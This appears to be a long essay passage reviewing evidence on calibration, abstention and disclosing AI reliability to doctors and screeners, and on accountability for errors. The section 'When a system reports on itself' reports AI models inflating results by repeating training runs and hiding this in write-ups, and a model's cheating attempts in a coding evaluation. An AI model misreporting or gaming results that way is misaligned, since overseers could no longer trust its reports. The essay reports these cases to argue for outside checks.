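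Expected calibration error measures the size of the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, but not the direction. Boie and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that an error of 0.10 means at least one in ten decisions will be confidently wrong. A model that assigned 80% confidence to every decision and was right 90% of the time would have the same error, but it would be underconfident.

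The Brier score has a different weakness, as it mixes calibration with accuracy. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to rank 15 models on 200 unpublished questions, some of which only someone who had been in a particular place could answer. The best two models scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Five did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options with 25% confidence each time. The paper's headline finding is that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but this rests on a tie, since the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had the same rounded Brier score as Claude Opus 4.6. Boie and colleagues' results are better evidence that accuracy and calibration can diverge.

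### Declining to answer

A system can also show its limits by declining to answer. Most tests discourage this because they score a wrong answer no lower than no answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a benchmarking firm, introduced a test of factual knowledge in which a right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and declining to answer counts as zero. Scores run from −100 to 100. Only 4 of the first 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The leader, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. It answered 53% of the questions correctly, but on the rest it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining.

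By early November 2026, the best score on a revised version of the test was Gemini 4 Carbon's 54. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) took this as a sign that even the best models were far from consistently reliable. The score alone can't show that, because a model that got 77% right and 23% wrong would score 54, but so would one that got 54% right and declined the rest. The second would be much safer to consult about a drug dose, since it would never give a wrong one.

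Doctors often need something between a single answer and no answer. A hospital could use a method called conformal prediction to produce a set of answers with a guaranteed chance, such as 90%, of including the right one.

1. It takes 99 past cases that the developer did not use in training and for which it knows the right answer. For each, it calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means that the model found the truth surprising.
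2. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold.
3. For a new patient, it keeps every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, it keeps every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives "benign" 96% and "malignant" 4%, the prediction set contains only "benign". If the probabilities are 78% and 22%, it contains both, and the doctor can see that the system has not ruled out cancer. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) states the guarantee as P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − α, where *Y* is the right answer, *C*(*X*) is the set for case *X*, and α is the error rate the user chose. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model will produce large sets.

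The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, which roughly means they come from the same mix of patients. A threshold set at Hospital A therefore has no guarantee at Hospital B. The 90% is also an average, so it can hide a much lower rate for a smaller group of patients, just as overall accuracy can.

A doctor could also misread the 90% as applying to the sets that contain a single answer. Suppose half of 1,000 sets contain both "benign" and "malignant". Those 500 cannot be wrong, so the 500 single-answer sets could include 100 errors, or one in five, without breaking the guarantee. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) addresses this by having the system give either one answer or none, and controlling the error rate among the answers it gives. That is closer to what a doctor needs, but a system could meet such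 a target by declining almost every case, so the hospital also needs to know how often it answers.

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used the size of prediction sets to measure language models' uncertainty about medical exam questions. Even highly accurate models often failed to abstain when uncertain. Adding an explicit option to abstain generally increased their uncertainty far more than removing details essential to the answer. This is worrying, because missing facts are a much better reason for doubt than an extra option. Part of the difference may be mechanical, though, since the extra option gives each set one more possible member.

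### When a system reports on itself

The methods above compare a system's confidence with answers that somebody else has checked. An experiment by the research group Epoch AI shows what can happen when a system reports on its own work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing time to invent a method for training AI models. Epoch then compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

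GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Their write-ups made the results look better. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good result more likely to occur by chance. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also barely acknowledged the earlier work the models had drawn their ideas from.

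The transcripts of the models' reasoning show that both recognised that the repeats would falsely inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This information did not reach the reader of the write-up, and poor self-knowledge does not explain why. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating intentionally, confused or behaving incoherently. Whichever it was, Dorsch and Moll's assumption that the machine will not mislead is unsafe for such systems. Epoch's staff had to check every result themselves.

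The experiment gives a hospital good reason to ask for the underlying cases before accepting a system's summary of its own performance. But it involved research over many hours, so it doesn't show that a model asked about one scan will misreport its confidence.

The result of an outside check also depends on what the checker counts as a success. METR, an independent evaluator, tried to estimate the length of the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure robust.

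Evaluators of diagnostic systems must likewise choose how to count the cases a system declines. A system that declines 100 of 1,000 scans and reads 855 of the other 900 correctly is 95% accurate if the evaluator excludes the declined scans, and 85.5% accurate if the evaluator counts them as failures. A hospital that sees only the 95% figure does not know that its radiologists will still have to read one scan in ten without the system's help.

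## Whether people decide better when told how reliable a system is

Giving radiologists a reliability figure for a diagnostic system may change both how often they follow the system and how well they decide. Following it more often improves their decisions only if the system is right in the extra cases, so an experiment that measures only how often people follow advice cannot show whether they decide better.

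The standard of comparison also matters. Researchers call it augmentation when a person working with a system does better than people do alone, and synergy when the pair also does better than the system alone. Synergy is the harder test in decision support, because anyone can match a system's accuracy by accepting all its recommendations. If a pair is less accurate than its system, the person's overrides have introduced more errors than they corrected.

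### When pairs beat their better half

The broadest recent evidence is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. On average, people with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person with AI would outperform about 70% of people without it. But among the 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

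An earlier meta-analysis by the same team mostly covered non-generative AI, which is closer to tools like the AFST. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better partner alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, pairs did better than people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, pairs did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

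The contrast is clear in one set of experiments from the 2024 analysis, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. People working alone correctly classified 55% of hotel reviews as real or fake, the AI 73%, and the pair 69%. With photographs of birds, people working alone were correct 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the pair 90%.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Another explanation is that people and the AI may have made different mistakes about the birds, so each could correct more of the other's errors. Average scores can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters because a reliability figure might help people judge when to defer, but it can't give them knowledge that the system lacks.

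The 2024 analysis also compared experiments that displayed the AI's confidence with those that did not, and found no significant difference in performance. The same was true of explanations. This is weak evidence against such displays, because the experiments differed in many other ways. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as exploratory for the same reason. To isolate the effect of a display, researchers have to choose at random who sees it.

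### A figure for the whole system

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested the effect of telling people a model's overall accuracy. They asked 1,994 online workers to predict whether people at real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Each worker made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and could then switch to it. Some workers received no accuracy figure, while others read that the model had been right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases. All workers saw the same model predictions for the 40 events.

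Workers who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate generally switched to its predictions more often than the other workers. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in switching. Halfway through, all workers learned that the model had been right in 80% of cases so far, and after that the stated accuracy accounted for only 1.4% of the variation.

Two further experiments tested what happens when people's experience of a model contradicts its stated accuracy. In the first, with 757 workers, some learned halfway through that the model had been right only 55% of the time. After that, whether they had originally read 60% or 90% made no detectable difference. In the second, with 1,042 workers, the stated figures were further apart, at 50% and 90%, and they still affected reliance after the model had performed equally poorly for both groups.

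Everyone saw the same predictions, so these experiments show that an accuracy claim changes behaviour by itself. A developer's inflated figure could therefore make doctors rely more on a product, especially before they have seen many of its results. But Yin and colleagues measured how often people followed the model and how much they said they trusted it, not whether they made better decisions. A bonus of ten cents per correct answer had no effect on reliance, but this is weak evidence about life-or-death choices.

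The best evidence that disclosure improves decisions comes from an experiment on lie detection, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024). Participants read game show transcripts and tried to tell truth from lies with the help of an AI adviser. When participants weren't told that their adviser was poor, they did worse than they would have alone. Their performance recovered when they were told how effective it was. A good adviser improved performance with or without disclosure.

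Telling participants in this experiment how reliable their adviser was undid the harm of bad advice, but they could also have avoided that harm by having no adviser. Disclosing reliability still helps a hospital that already has a poor system, or a system that works badly for some of its patients. It is less relevant when the system is better than the hospital's doctors, because the main risk then is that doctors will override good advice.

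*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a more recent experiment that illustrates that risk. Participants were told that an AI had historically been right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose substantially when they saw its answers, but only to 49.8%. Participants who accepted every answer would have scored about 76% if the AI did as well on these questions as it had before. Explanations then raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%. The experiment compared people before and after they saw each kind of help, so it can't show how being told the 76% figure affected them. It suggests that people can know a system's good record and still make little use of it.

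### Confidence in the case at hand

A reliability score for each case, like the one Dorsch and Deroy propose for the AFST, might do better. In support, they cite *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), which found that such scores helped people calibrate their reliance. It didn't find that the scores made decisions more accurate, although Dorsch and Deroy cite it for that too.

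Zhang and colleagues asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in a 1994 US census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases with feedback, each worker made 40 predictions. For each one, the worker chose an answer, received information about the AI, and then decided whether to use their own prediction or the AI's. For half the workers, this information included the AI's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it would be right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these numbers closely matched how often the AI was right.

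Workers who saw the confidence scores relied more on the AI when its confidence was above 80%. Workers who did not see them relied on it about equally at every level. The display therefore improved calibration, as the researchers had predicted. They had also predicted that it would make final decisions more accurate, but it made no significant difference to accuracy. The workers' own predictions were right 65% of the time and the AI's 75%.

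The researchers attribute this to the workers and the AI finding the same cases hard. Confidence scores help a worker only if she can do better than the AI on the cases where its confidence is low. Suppose an AI reports high confidence in 60 cases and gets 54 right, and reports low confidence in 40 and gets 22 right. Following it every time produces 76 correct decisions. A worker who follows it in the 60 high-confidence cases but decides the other 40 herself, getting 20 right, ends up with 74. If she has other information and gets 28 of the 40 right, she reaches 82.

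Workers in the experiment had little to add to the AI's predictions. Some knew each person's marital status when the AI did not, but the AI was almost as accurate without it (83% rather than 84%). With only 36 workers on each side of the comparison, a modest improvement could also have gone undetected. In a second experiment, showing nine more workers how much each fact had contributed to the AI's prediction improved neither calibration nor accuracy, but nine people are too few to settle whether explanations help.

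Dorsch and Deroy also cite *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) for the claim that reliability scores affect whether people believe an AI's predictions, as long as the scores are well calibrated. The paper's experiment gives reason to doubt that the scores need to be well calibrated. It again used the speed-dating task, with 1,224 online workers who all saw a confidence score with each prediction. The scores were between 50% and 80% for some workers and between 80% and 100% for others.

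In half of the experiment's conditions, the models got only 11 of the first 20 predictions right. Workers who saw high confidence for these predictions rated them 7.2 percentage points more likely to be correct than workers who saw low confidence for the same predictions. The workers had not yet received feedback, so they could not know that scores of 80% or more were far too high. People will believe a badly inflated score, even though it lacks the calibration that would make believing it reasonable.

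Belief did not translate clearly into action. Higher confidence had no reliable effect on how often workers switched to the model's prediction, but raising the model's stated overall accuracy from 60% to 90% increased switching by 5.5 percentage points in the same conditions. Rechkemmer and Yin used a low-stakes task and people without special training, and they warn against applying the results directly to other settings. Still, their findings show why surveying users about whether they believe a system is a poor substitute for measuring their decisions.

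*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reviews earlier studies and concludes that numerical confidence and feature-based explanations do not consistently improve calibration and can make people rely on AI too much. It suggests that expressing uncertainty in words may work better, and that asking people to reflect on their own confidence can help.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also found that each one-point rise in participants' confidence before they saw the AI's answer was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting that answer when it conflicted with theirs, which fits the second suggestion. Someone deciding whether to defer to a system has to compare its chance of being right with her own, so showing her the system's chance helps little if she badly misjudges her own.

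Motivation also affects how well people decide with an AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) compared incentive schemes for people working with an AI. Across schemes, the pair's average score ranged from 0.48 to 0.57 on tasks where people were better than the AI, and from 0.81 to 0.87 where the AI was better. Yin and colleagues' flat bonus for each correct answer had made no difference to reliance, so how an incentive is designed may matter more than whether there is one. A hospital that pays radiologists by the number of scans they read may gain little from a good confidence display if the radiologists have no time to act on it.

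### The word on the label

Developers can also communicate reliability through the words they use to describe a product. Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, tested whether calling driving aids "trustworthy" or "reliable" affects how people see them. They had 478 online participants read a text about guidelines for either trustworthy or reliable AI, then judge three scenarios and answer eight questions about accepting the technology.

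The label made no significant difference to how accountable participants held the AI (3.47 on a five-point scale for "trustworthy" and 3.53 for "reliable") or how much they blamed it (3.50 and 3.52). It also did not affect their confidence in using the AI or their overall acceptance of it. Participants in the "trustworthy" group were more likely to agree that the AI would be easy to learn to use and that it cares about people's well-being.

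The finding about ease of use only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.048), and with eight independent questions there would be about a one-in-three chance of at least one such result even if the label had no effect. The finding about well-being is statistically stronger (*p* = 0.003), but Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge that their own wording may have produced it, because they wrote in the text on trustworthy AI that it "should care about ethical norms".

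The experiment suggests that a company would lose little acceptance by calling its driving aid reliable instead of trustworthy. It can't show whether either word helps drivers decide when to take over, because participants made no driving decisions.

### Evidence from professionals

Most of these experiments used online workers who had little to lose. Doctors might use reliability information better, because they have training and may know things about a patient that the system does not. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings.

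The second mistake is easy to make. Suppose the probability of cancer is 50% before anyone looks at a scan, and the radiologist and the system each put it at 80% afterward. If they used independent evidence, the combined odds would be 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94%. If both are reacting to the same shadow, the probability is still about 80%. Even a perfectly calibrated score would not prevent this mistake, because it doesn't measure how far the system's errors overlap with the radiologist's. Separate error rates for cases where the two agree and cases where they disagree would be more useful, as they would for the deferential radiologist.

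Health workers say they want reliable systems. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies and identified reliability, transparency and training among the main influences on trust. But 16 of the studies were qualitative and four were surveys, so the evidence is mostly about attitudes.

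The same limit applies to *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues, 2026), in which 68 clinicians each responded to one of three written scenarios. Clinicians rated the AI as less explainable in emergency triage than in intensive care or cancer treatment, but their ratings of its trustworthiness did not differ significantly. With only about 23 clinicians per scenario, the study could easily have missed a difference in trust.

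### The Allegheny tool in use

The AFST provides evidence about professionals making real decisions. When someone reports suspected maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the tool combines hundreds of pieces of data into a risk score. If the score is above a set threshold, an investigation is mandatory unless a supervisor approves an exception. Below the threshold, the screener decides, using the score as one piece of information among others.

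In interviews by Kawakami and colleagues (2022), summarised by Dorsch and Deroy, screeners said they considered factors the tool cannot capture, such as a caller's motives or a cultural misunderstanding. They also watched for "retaliation reports", in which parents in a custody dispute repeatedly report each other. These reports can inflate a family's score because the tool tends to raise it as allegations accumulate.

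Unlike the workers in Zhang and colleagues' study, these screeners have knowledge they could use to correct the system's errors. They also wanted counterfactual explanations, which could show how much repeated allegations had raised a score. Interviews can identify such needs but cannot establish that meeting them would improve decisions.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a period when a technical fault caused the AFST to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had no second score to alert them to the error. They probably relied on other information about the families, although a study of an accidental fault cannot isolate the cause.

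This study is better evidence of how trained staff treat a faulty system than a speed-dating task is. But a score counted as "wrong" here if it differed from what the tool should have calculated. Even a correctly calculated score can be a bad guide to whether a child is safe, because it predicts future involvement with child-welfare services, which depends partly on what those services decide. The study therefore shows that staff noticed many of the tool's malfunctions, but it doesn't show that they protected more children.

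Dorsch and Deroy conclude from the field research that screeners do not rely on the AFST too much. If they are right, the second score they propose would need mainly to stop screeners from ignoring good recommendations. Neither field study tested whether such a score does this. The county could find out by showing the second score to a random half of its screeners and comparing the two groups' decisions, but it would need a measure of harm to children that did not depend on those decisions.

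### Changing who does what

The evidence does not support Dorsch and Deroy's claim that communicating reliability is enough, if "enough" means that people will then follow a system when it is right and depart from it when it is wrong. Confidence scores can lead people to rely on a system more when it is more likely to be right, and disclosing its reliability can protect them from relying on a poor one. But whether they decide better also depends on what relevant information they have that the system lacks, how well they judge their own ability, and what their job allows them to do when they doubt its advice.

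An alternative is to divide the work differently. In almost all of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. These showed a small average gain over the better of the two working alone, but it was not statistically significant. In the larger 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour had significantly better results, both against people alone and against the better of the two. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments might explain this.

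A Swedish mammography trial provides stronger evidence because it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two screening methods. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest scores. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms.

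Some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always a benefit. A fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings is better evidence of benefit, because these include cancers that screening missed. These between-screening cancers were 12% less common with AI, but a difference of this size could have arisen by chance.

The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the new division of work. The radiologists also saw the system's risk scores, which may have changed how they read the scans. But the screening programme had already decided which mammograms needed a second reader, so the arrangement didn't depend on each radiologist using a reliability figure to decide when to defer. To assign second readers safely, a programme has to know how often the system gives a low score to a woman who has cancer, even if its radiologists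 never see that error rate.

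## How reliability information supports shared accountability

Reliability information may be valuable even when it does little to improve an individual's decisions, because it can help settle who should answer for an error.

1. It is unfair to hold people to account for taking a risk if they did not know about it and could not reasonably have found out.
2. Reliability information makes the risks of a decision support system knowable.
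3. The people and organisations around a system make different decisions, so they need different information.
4. A record of what each of them knew, or should have found out, therefore shows what each must answer for.

The argument concerns accountability for taking a risk, which is narrower than accountability for a harm. Kiener's lorry driver owes the parents an answer even though he drove carefully, but it would be unfair to demand that he justify a risk he could not have discovered. Because the argument excuses only those who "could not reasonably have found out" about a risk, a developer cannot escape accountability by not testing its product.

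The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may have sepsis, shows how the people running a system can be unaware of its risks. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, hundreds of US hospitals used the model before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. Doctors could not easily see this error rate, because they received alerts one patient at a time and got none for the patients the model missed. It would have been unfair to ask one of those doctors why she had relied on the model, but her hospital had less of an excuse because it held the records needed to calculate the error rate.

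### One error traced through four roles

Suppose Hospital B buys the cancer-detection tool whose precision falls from 47% to 14% there because fewer of its patients have cancer. The table lists what each party needs to know.

| Role | Information needed | At Hospital B | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Error rates and the population tested | Precision was 47% where one patient in ten had cancer | Testing the tool properly and stating where the figures apply |
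| Hospital | Error rates among its own patients, measured repeatedly | Precision is 14% | Choosing the tool, setting its threshold and telling staff how it performs |
| Clinician | A calibrated figure for this case, and authority to depart from it | Perhaps 8% for a faint shadow, when flagged scans average 14% | Recommending a biopsy, another test or neither |
| Patient | An explanation, the alternatives and a way to contest the decision | About six in seven flagged patients do not have cancer | Nothing: the others answer to her |

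If the developer disclosed the tool's recall and false-alarm rate, the hospital could predict most of the fall in precision before installing the tool. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, an ethics framework, recommends documenting any differences between a hospital's patients and the people whose data the developer used. But the recall and false-alarm rate may change with new patients or scanners, so the hospital also has to measure them.

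Precision is much easier to measure than recall. If 16 of the first 114 flagged patients have cancer, the hospital can be confident that precision is far below 47%. But only 20 of those 1,000 patients have cancer, and finding 16 of them is consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 58% to 92%. A small hospital would therefore need to pool its results with other hospitals to learn how many cancers the tool misses. It also has to repeat the checks, because performance can drift as patients, equipment or the software change.

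*Computer Says*, an August 2026 editorial in Bioethics Today, argues that a system's output should show clinicians how uncertain its prediction is and that the prediction depends on particular, possibly limited, data. A warning that the developer tested the system on few patients like the one being treated might help a clinician more than a prediction given to another decimal place.

Now suppose the tool flags a healthy woman's lung scan at Hospital B. Her doctor orders a needle biopsy, which punctures her lung. The doctor explains that the biopsy was reasonable because the screen displayed a 47% chance of cancer. The hospital had copied that figure from the developer's brochure.

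If the brochure stated which population was tested, the hospital must explain why it used the figure for different patients. If it did not, the developer must answer for the omission, and the hospital must still explain why it did not ask or check. If the hospital had measured 14% and displayed it, the doctor would have to explain why she did not order a second scan first. She might have a good answer, since a 14% chance of cancer can justify a biopsy. In that case nobody may be at fault, but the hospital still owes the woman treatment and an explanation.

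The same injury can therefore lead to different questions for different people, depending on what information reached them.

### How medical staff already account for decisions

Observational studies of medical work support the claim that different people need different information. In *Holding AI to Account*, Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022) drew on three ethnographic studies of breast cancer care. They use "accountable" more broadly than Bovens does, to mean that staff make their actions understandable to colleagues, usually before anything has gone wrong.

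In one UK screening programme, a radiographer and two radiologists used a shared form for each mammogram. The radiographer who took the images noted how she had set up the machine and the woman's medical history. The first radiologist to read the images then recorded whether to recall the woman and added a comment, which could be as short as "new". The second radiologist read them and added another comment. An outsider would learn little from these notes, but each person was writing for a colleague who knew how to read them.

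In the second study, doctors, nurses and administrators met to plan treatment. The responsible clinician gave the patient's history, a radiologist showed the images and a pathologist reported on the tissue. Others at the meeting could question them before the clinician recorded a decision. Procter and colleagues observe that this process made everyone present potentially accountable for the result.

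The third study followed radiologists using a prototype meant to replace the first of the two mammogram readers. It marked suspicious areas without giving reasons, so radiologists who disagreed with a mark had to work out their own explanation. One dismissed a mark as an artefact, saying that the computer often marked things along the edge of the film. Radiologists built up a "biography" of the system from such experiences, which Procter and colleagues thought was probably partial and inaccurate. The prototype never went into routine use. Procter and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of explanations, but the prototype also produced many false prompts, which might have been enough to keep it out of use.

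They propose turning these memories into a shared record of each case, including the system's output, what staff did with it and why, and the eventual diagnosis. A radiologist could look up how the system had performed on similar scans, and be more cautious if the record contained none. Auditors could search the same record for drift. At Hospital B, the record could supply the local error rate and evidence of what the doctor knew when she ordered the biopsy.

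This remains a proposal, and keeping such a record would use up some of the staff time that AI is supposed to save. The record might also be incomplete. Procter and colleagues recount a study by the sociologists Harold Garfinkel and Egon Bittner of a Californian psychiatric clinic in the 1950s. The clinic's files lacked information that outside researchers wanted because staff had written them for colleagues who already knew the patients and its procedures. An investigator reading Hospital B's record would also be an outsider, and staff who expect an investigator may write more defensively. The hospital could reduce both problems by automatically saving the figure shown on screen and asking doctors to write down only their reasons for following or rejecting it.

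### Trusting the institution around the tool

A patient who depends on all these people and records may not know what she is supposed to trust. Purves, Sturm and Madock argue in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the AI system to be trusted is a distributed system embedded in an institution. They limit their account to decisions about whether a person qualifies for beneficial or harmful treatment, which would cover deciding to investigate a family and arguably deciding to perform a biopsy.

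On their account, a trustworthy system is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts of its setting, and publicly provides evidence of both. They want to avoid both restricting trustworthiness to full moral agents and reducing it to reliability.

Hospitals A and B run identical software, but Hospital B's system as a whole is less competent if its doctors act on the wrong figure. Publishing the 14% figure would provide evidence of how the tool performs, but it would make the system responsive only if the hospital also changed something, for example by requiring a second scan before any biopsy. Purves and colleagues thus add responsiveness to the argument from reliability information, since everyone could have accurate figures and still do nothing about them.

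*Trustworthy AI*, a paper critical of that phrase, warns against confusing trust in a technology with trust in the social system that manages it, which it compares to confusing trust in a prisoner with trust in a prison system. The warning is fair, because a patient could believe the software is trustworthy when only the hospital has earned her trust. But the institution is the right thing to examine for accountability, since software cannot be held responsible.

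An institution still needs individuals who understand what it is doing. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) describes control as distributed among developers, managers, doctors and patients. One of its conditions for meaningful control is that at least one person understands the technology's real capabilities and recognises their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. Hospital B would fail this condition if its purchasing department knew which patients the developer had tested, its cancer department knew how rare the disease was locally, and nobody put the two facts together.

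### Contesting a single decision

The woman with the punctured lung could use the 14% figure to argue that Hospital B should change how it uses the tool, but she could not tell from it whether her doctor had made a mistake in her case. *Accuracy is not all you need!* argues that performance figures help people challenge a system as a whole, but that people need to know the reasons for an individual decision to challenge it. A patient might accept every fact in her file and still object to how her doctor weighed those facts.

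The paper uses this point against those who think only outcomes matter. If explanations help supervisors catch errors, patients object and developers find the cause, they should improve outcomes over time. Explanations have had mixed results in experiments, but the paper suggests this is because common methods have not really helped people understand the systems. It cites a few studies with more promising results, in which explanations designed for a particular task made errors easier to check and reduced overreliance.

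The paper also gives examples of supporting roles for AI in which people can still explain the final decision themselves. One sepsis system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would reduce uncertainty, so a doctor can justify her diagnosis by the test results. In another example, a health insurer's software automatically pays claims that score highly, and an employee assesses the rest without AI advice. Anyone whose claim the company rejects can ask that employee why. Hospital B could similarly use a flag only to prompt a second scan, and decide whether to do a biopsy based on that scan.

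This arrangement makes decisions easier to contest, but the hospital would still need reliability figures. If a system fails to suggest the test that would have found a disease, the doctor may give a clear explanation of a wrong diagnosis. The hospital would learn how often this happens only by comparing diagnoses with later outcomes.

### Does disclosure shift the blame?

Disclosure could also help a developer or hospital shift blame onto the user. If a doctor follows a recommendation marked "80%" and it turns out to be wrong, the developer can say it told her that the system's confidence was only 80%. A doctor already at risk of becoming a moral crumple zone would now face written evidence that she knew the recommendation might be wrong.

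But a hospital that introduces a system on those terms has accepted in advance that about 20 in 100 such recommendations will be wrong. The doctor should have to explain why it was reasonable to follow the recommendation for this patient, especially if she had evidence that it was one of the 20. This does not make her accountable for the choice of system, the quality of its testing or the threshold. If the hospital gave her no authority to depart from the recommendation, the warning shifts very little accountability to her.

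Juries may not reason this way. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in imaginary lawsuits against a radiologist. In one, the radiologist had missed a patient's brain bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case involved no AI. Half did so when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

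Some participants were also told the AI's error rates. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives these as a 1% chance that a scan the AI cleared was abnormal, or a 50% chance that a scan it flagged was normal. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, the 1% figure reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suggests that people tend to assume AI is always right and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn otherwise. That makes sense for the 50% figure but fits the 1% figure less well, because such a low error rate makes the AI look very good. Participants given the 1% figure may instead have concluded that this bleed was unusually hard to see.

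The experiment is mildly reassuring about disclosure, but it doesn't test the "you were told" defence, because it varied what jurors knew about the AI's errors and not what the radiologist had known when reading the scan. The experiment also reveals a bad incentive. If jurors punish radiologists for disagreeing with an AI that proves right, a cautious radiologist has a reason to act on every flag, including the 86% at Hospital B that are false.

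In a study announced by Penn State, the same researchers later tested whether the way a hospital organises the work affects blame. Nearly 75% of mock jurors thought that a radiologist who had reviewed a scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice and reached the same wrong conclusion. A hospital's procedures can therefore reduce the blame placed on its staff even when they do not prevent the error.

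### Figures that staff cannot act on

At the Epic model's 12% precision, staff have to check about eight alerts to find one patient with sepsis. If each check took 15 minutes, finding each case would take two hours. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns that frequent, non-specific alerts lead staff to override or disable decision support. Beger (2025), in the opinion paper *Not someone, but something*, worries about the opposite, that time pressure will make it easiest for clinicians to defer. In both cases, a doctor may know the error rate but have no time to act on it.

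A more reliable AI can make people less careful. *Accuracy is not all you need!* describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of an AI. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate put in less effort and did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate.

Staff may also lack the standing to act. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that a medical AI system can wrong clinicians as well as patients if its design and the practices around it leave no room for what they know. Inviting people to participate does not solve this if nobody takes what they say into account. A nurse who sees that an alert is mistaken gains little from a confidence score if only a consultant can dismiss the alert.

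A clinician who knows that an AI tool may be wrong is accountable for failing to prevent an error only if she also had the time and authority to act. The record of her decision should therefore include her workload and the options open to her, as well as the reliability figures she saw. If a hospital allows two minutes per scan, its managers should answer for errors that take ten minutes to catch.

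### Errors that no figure predicts

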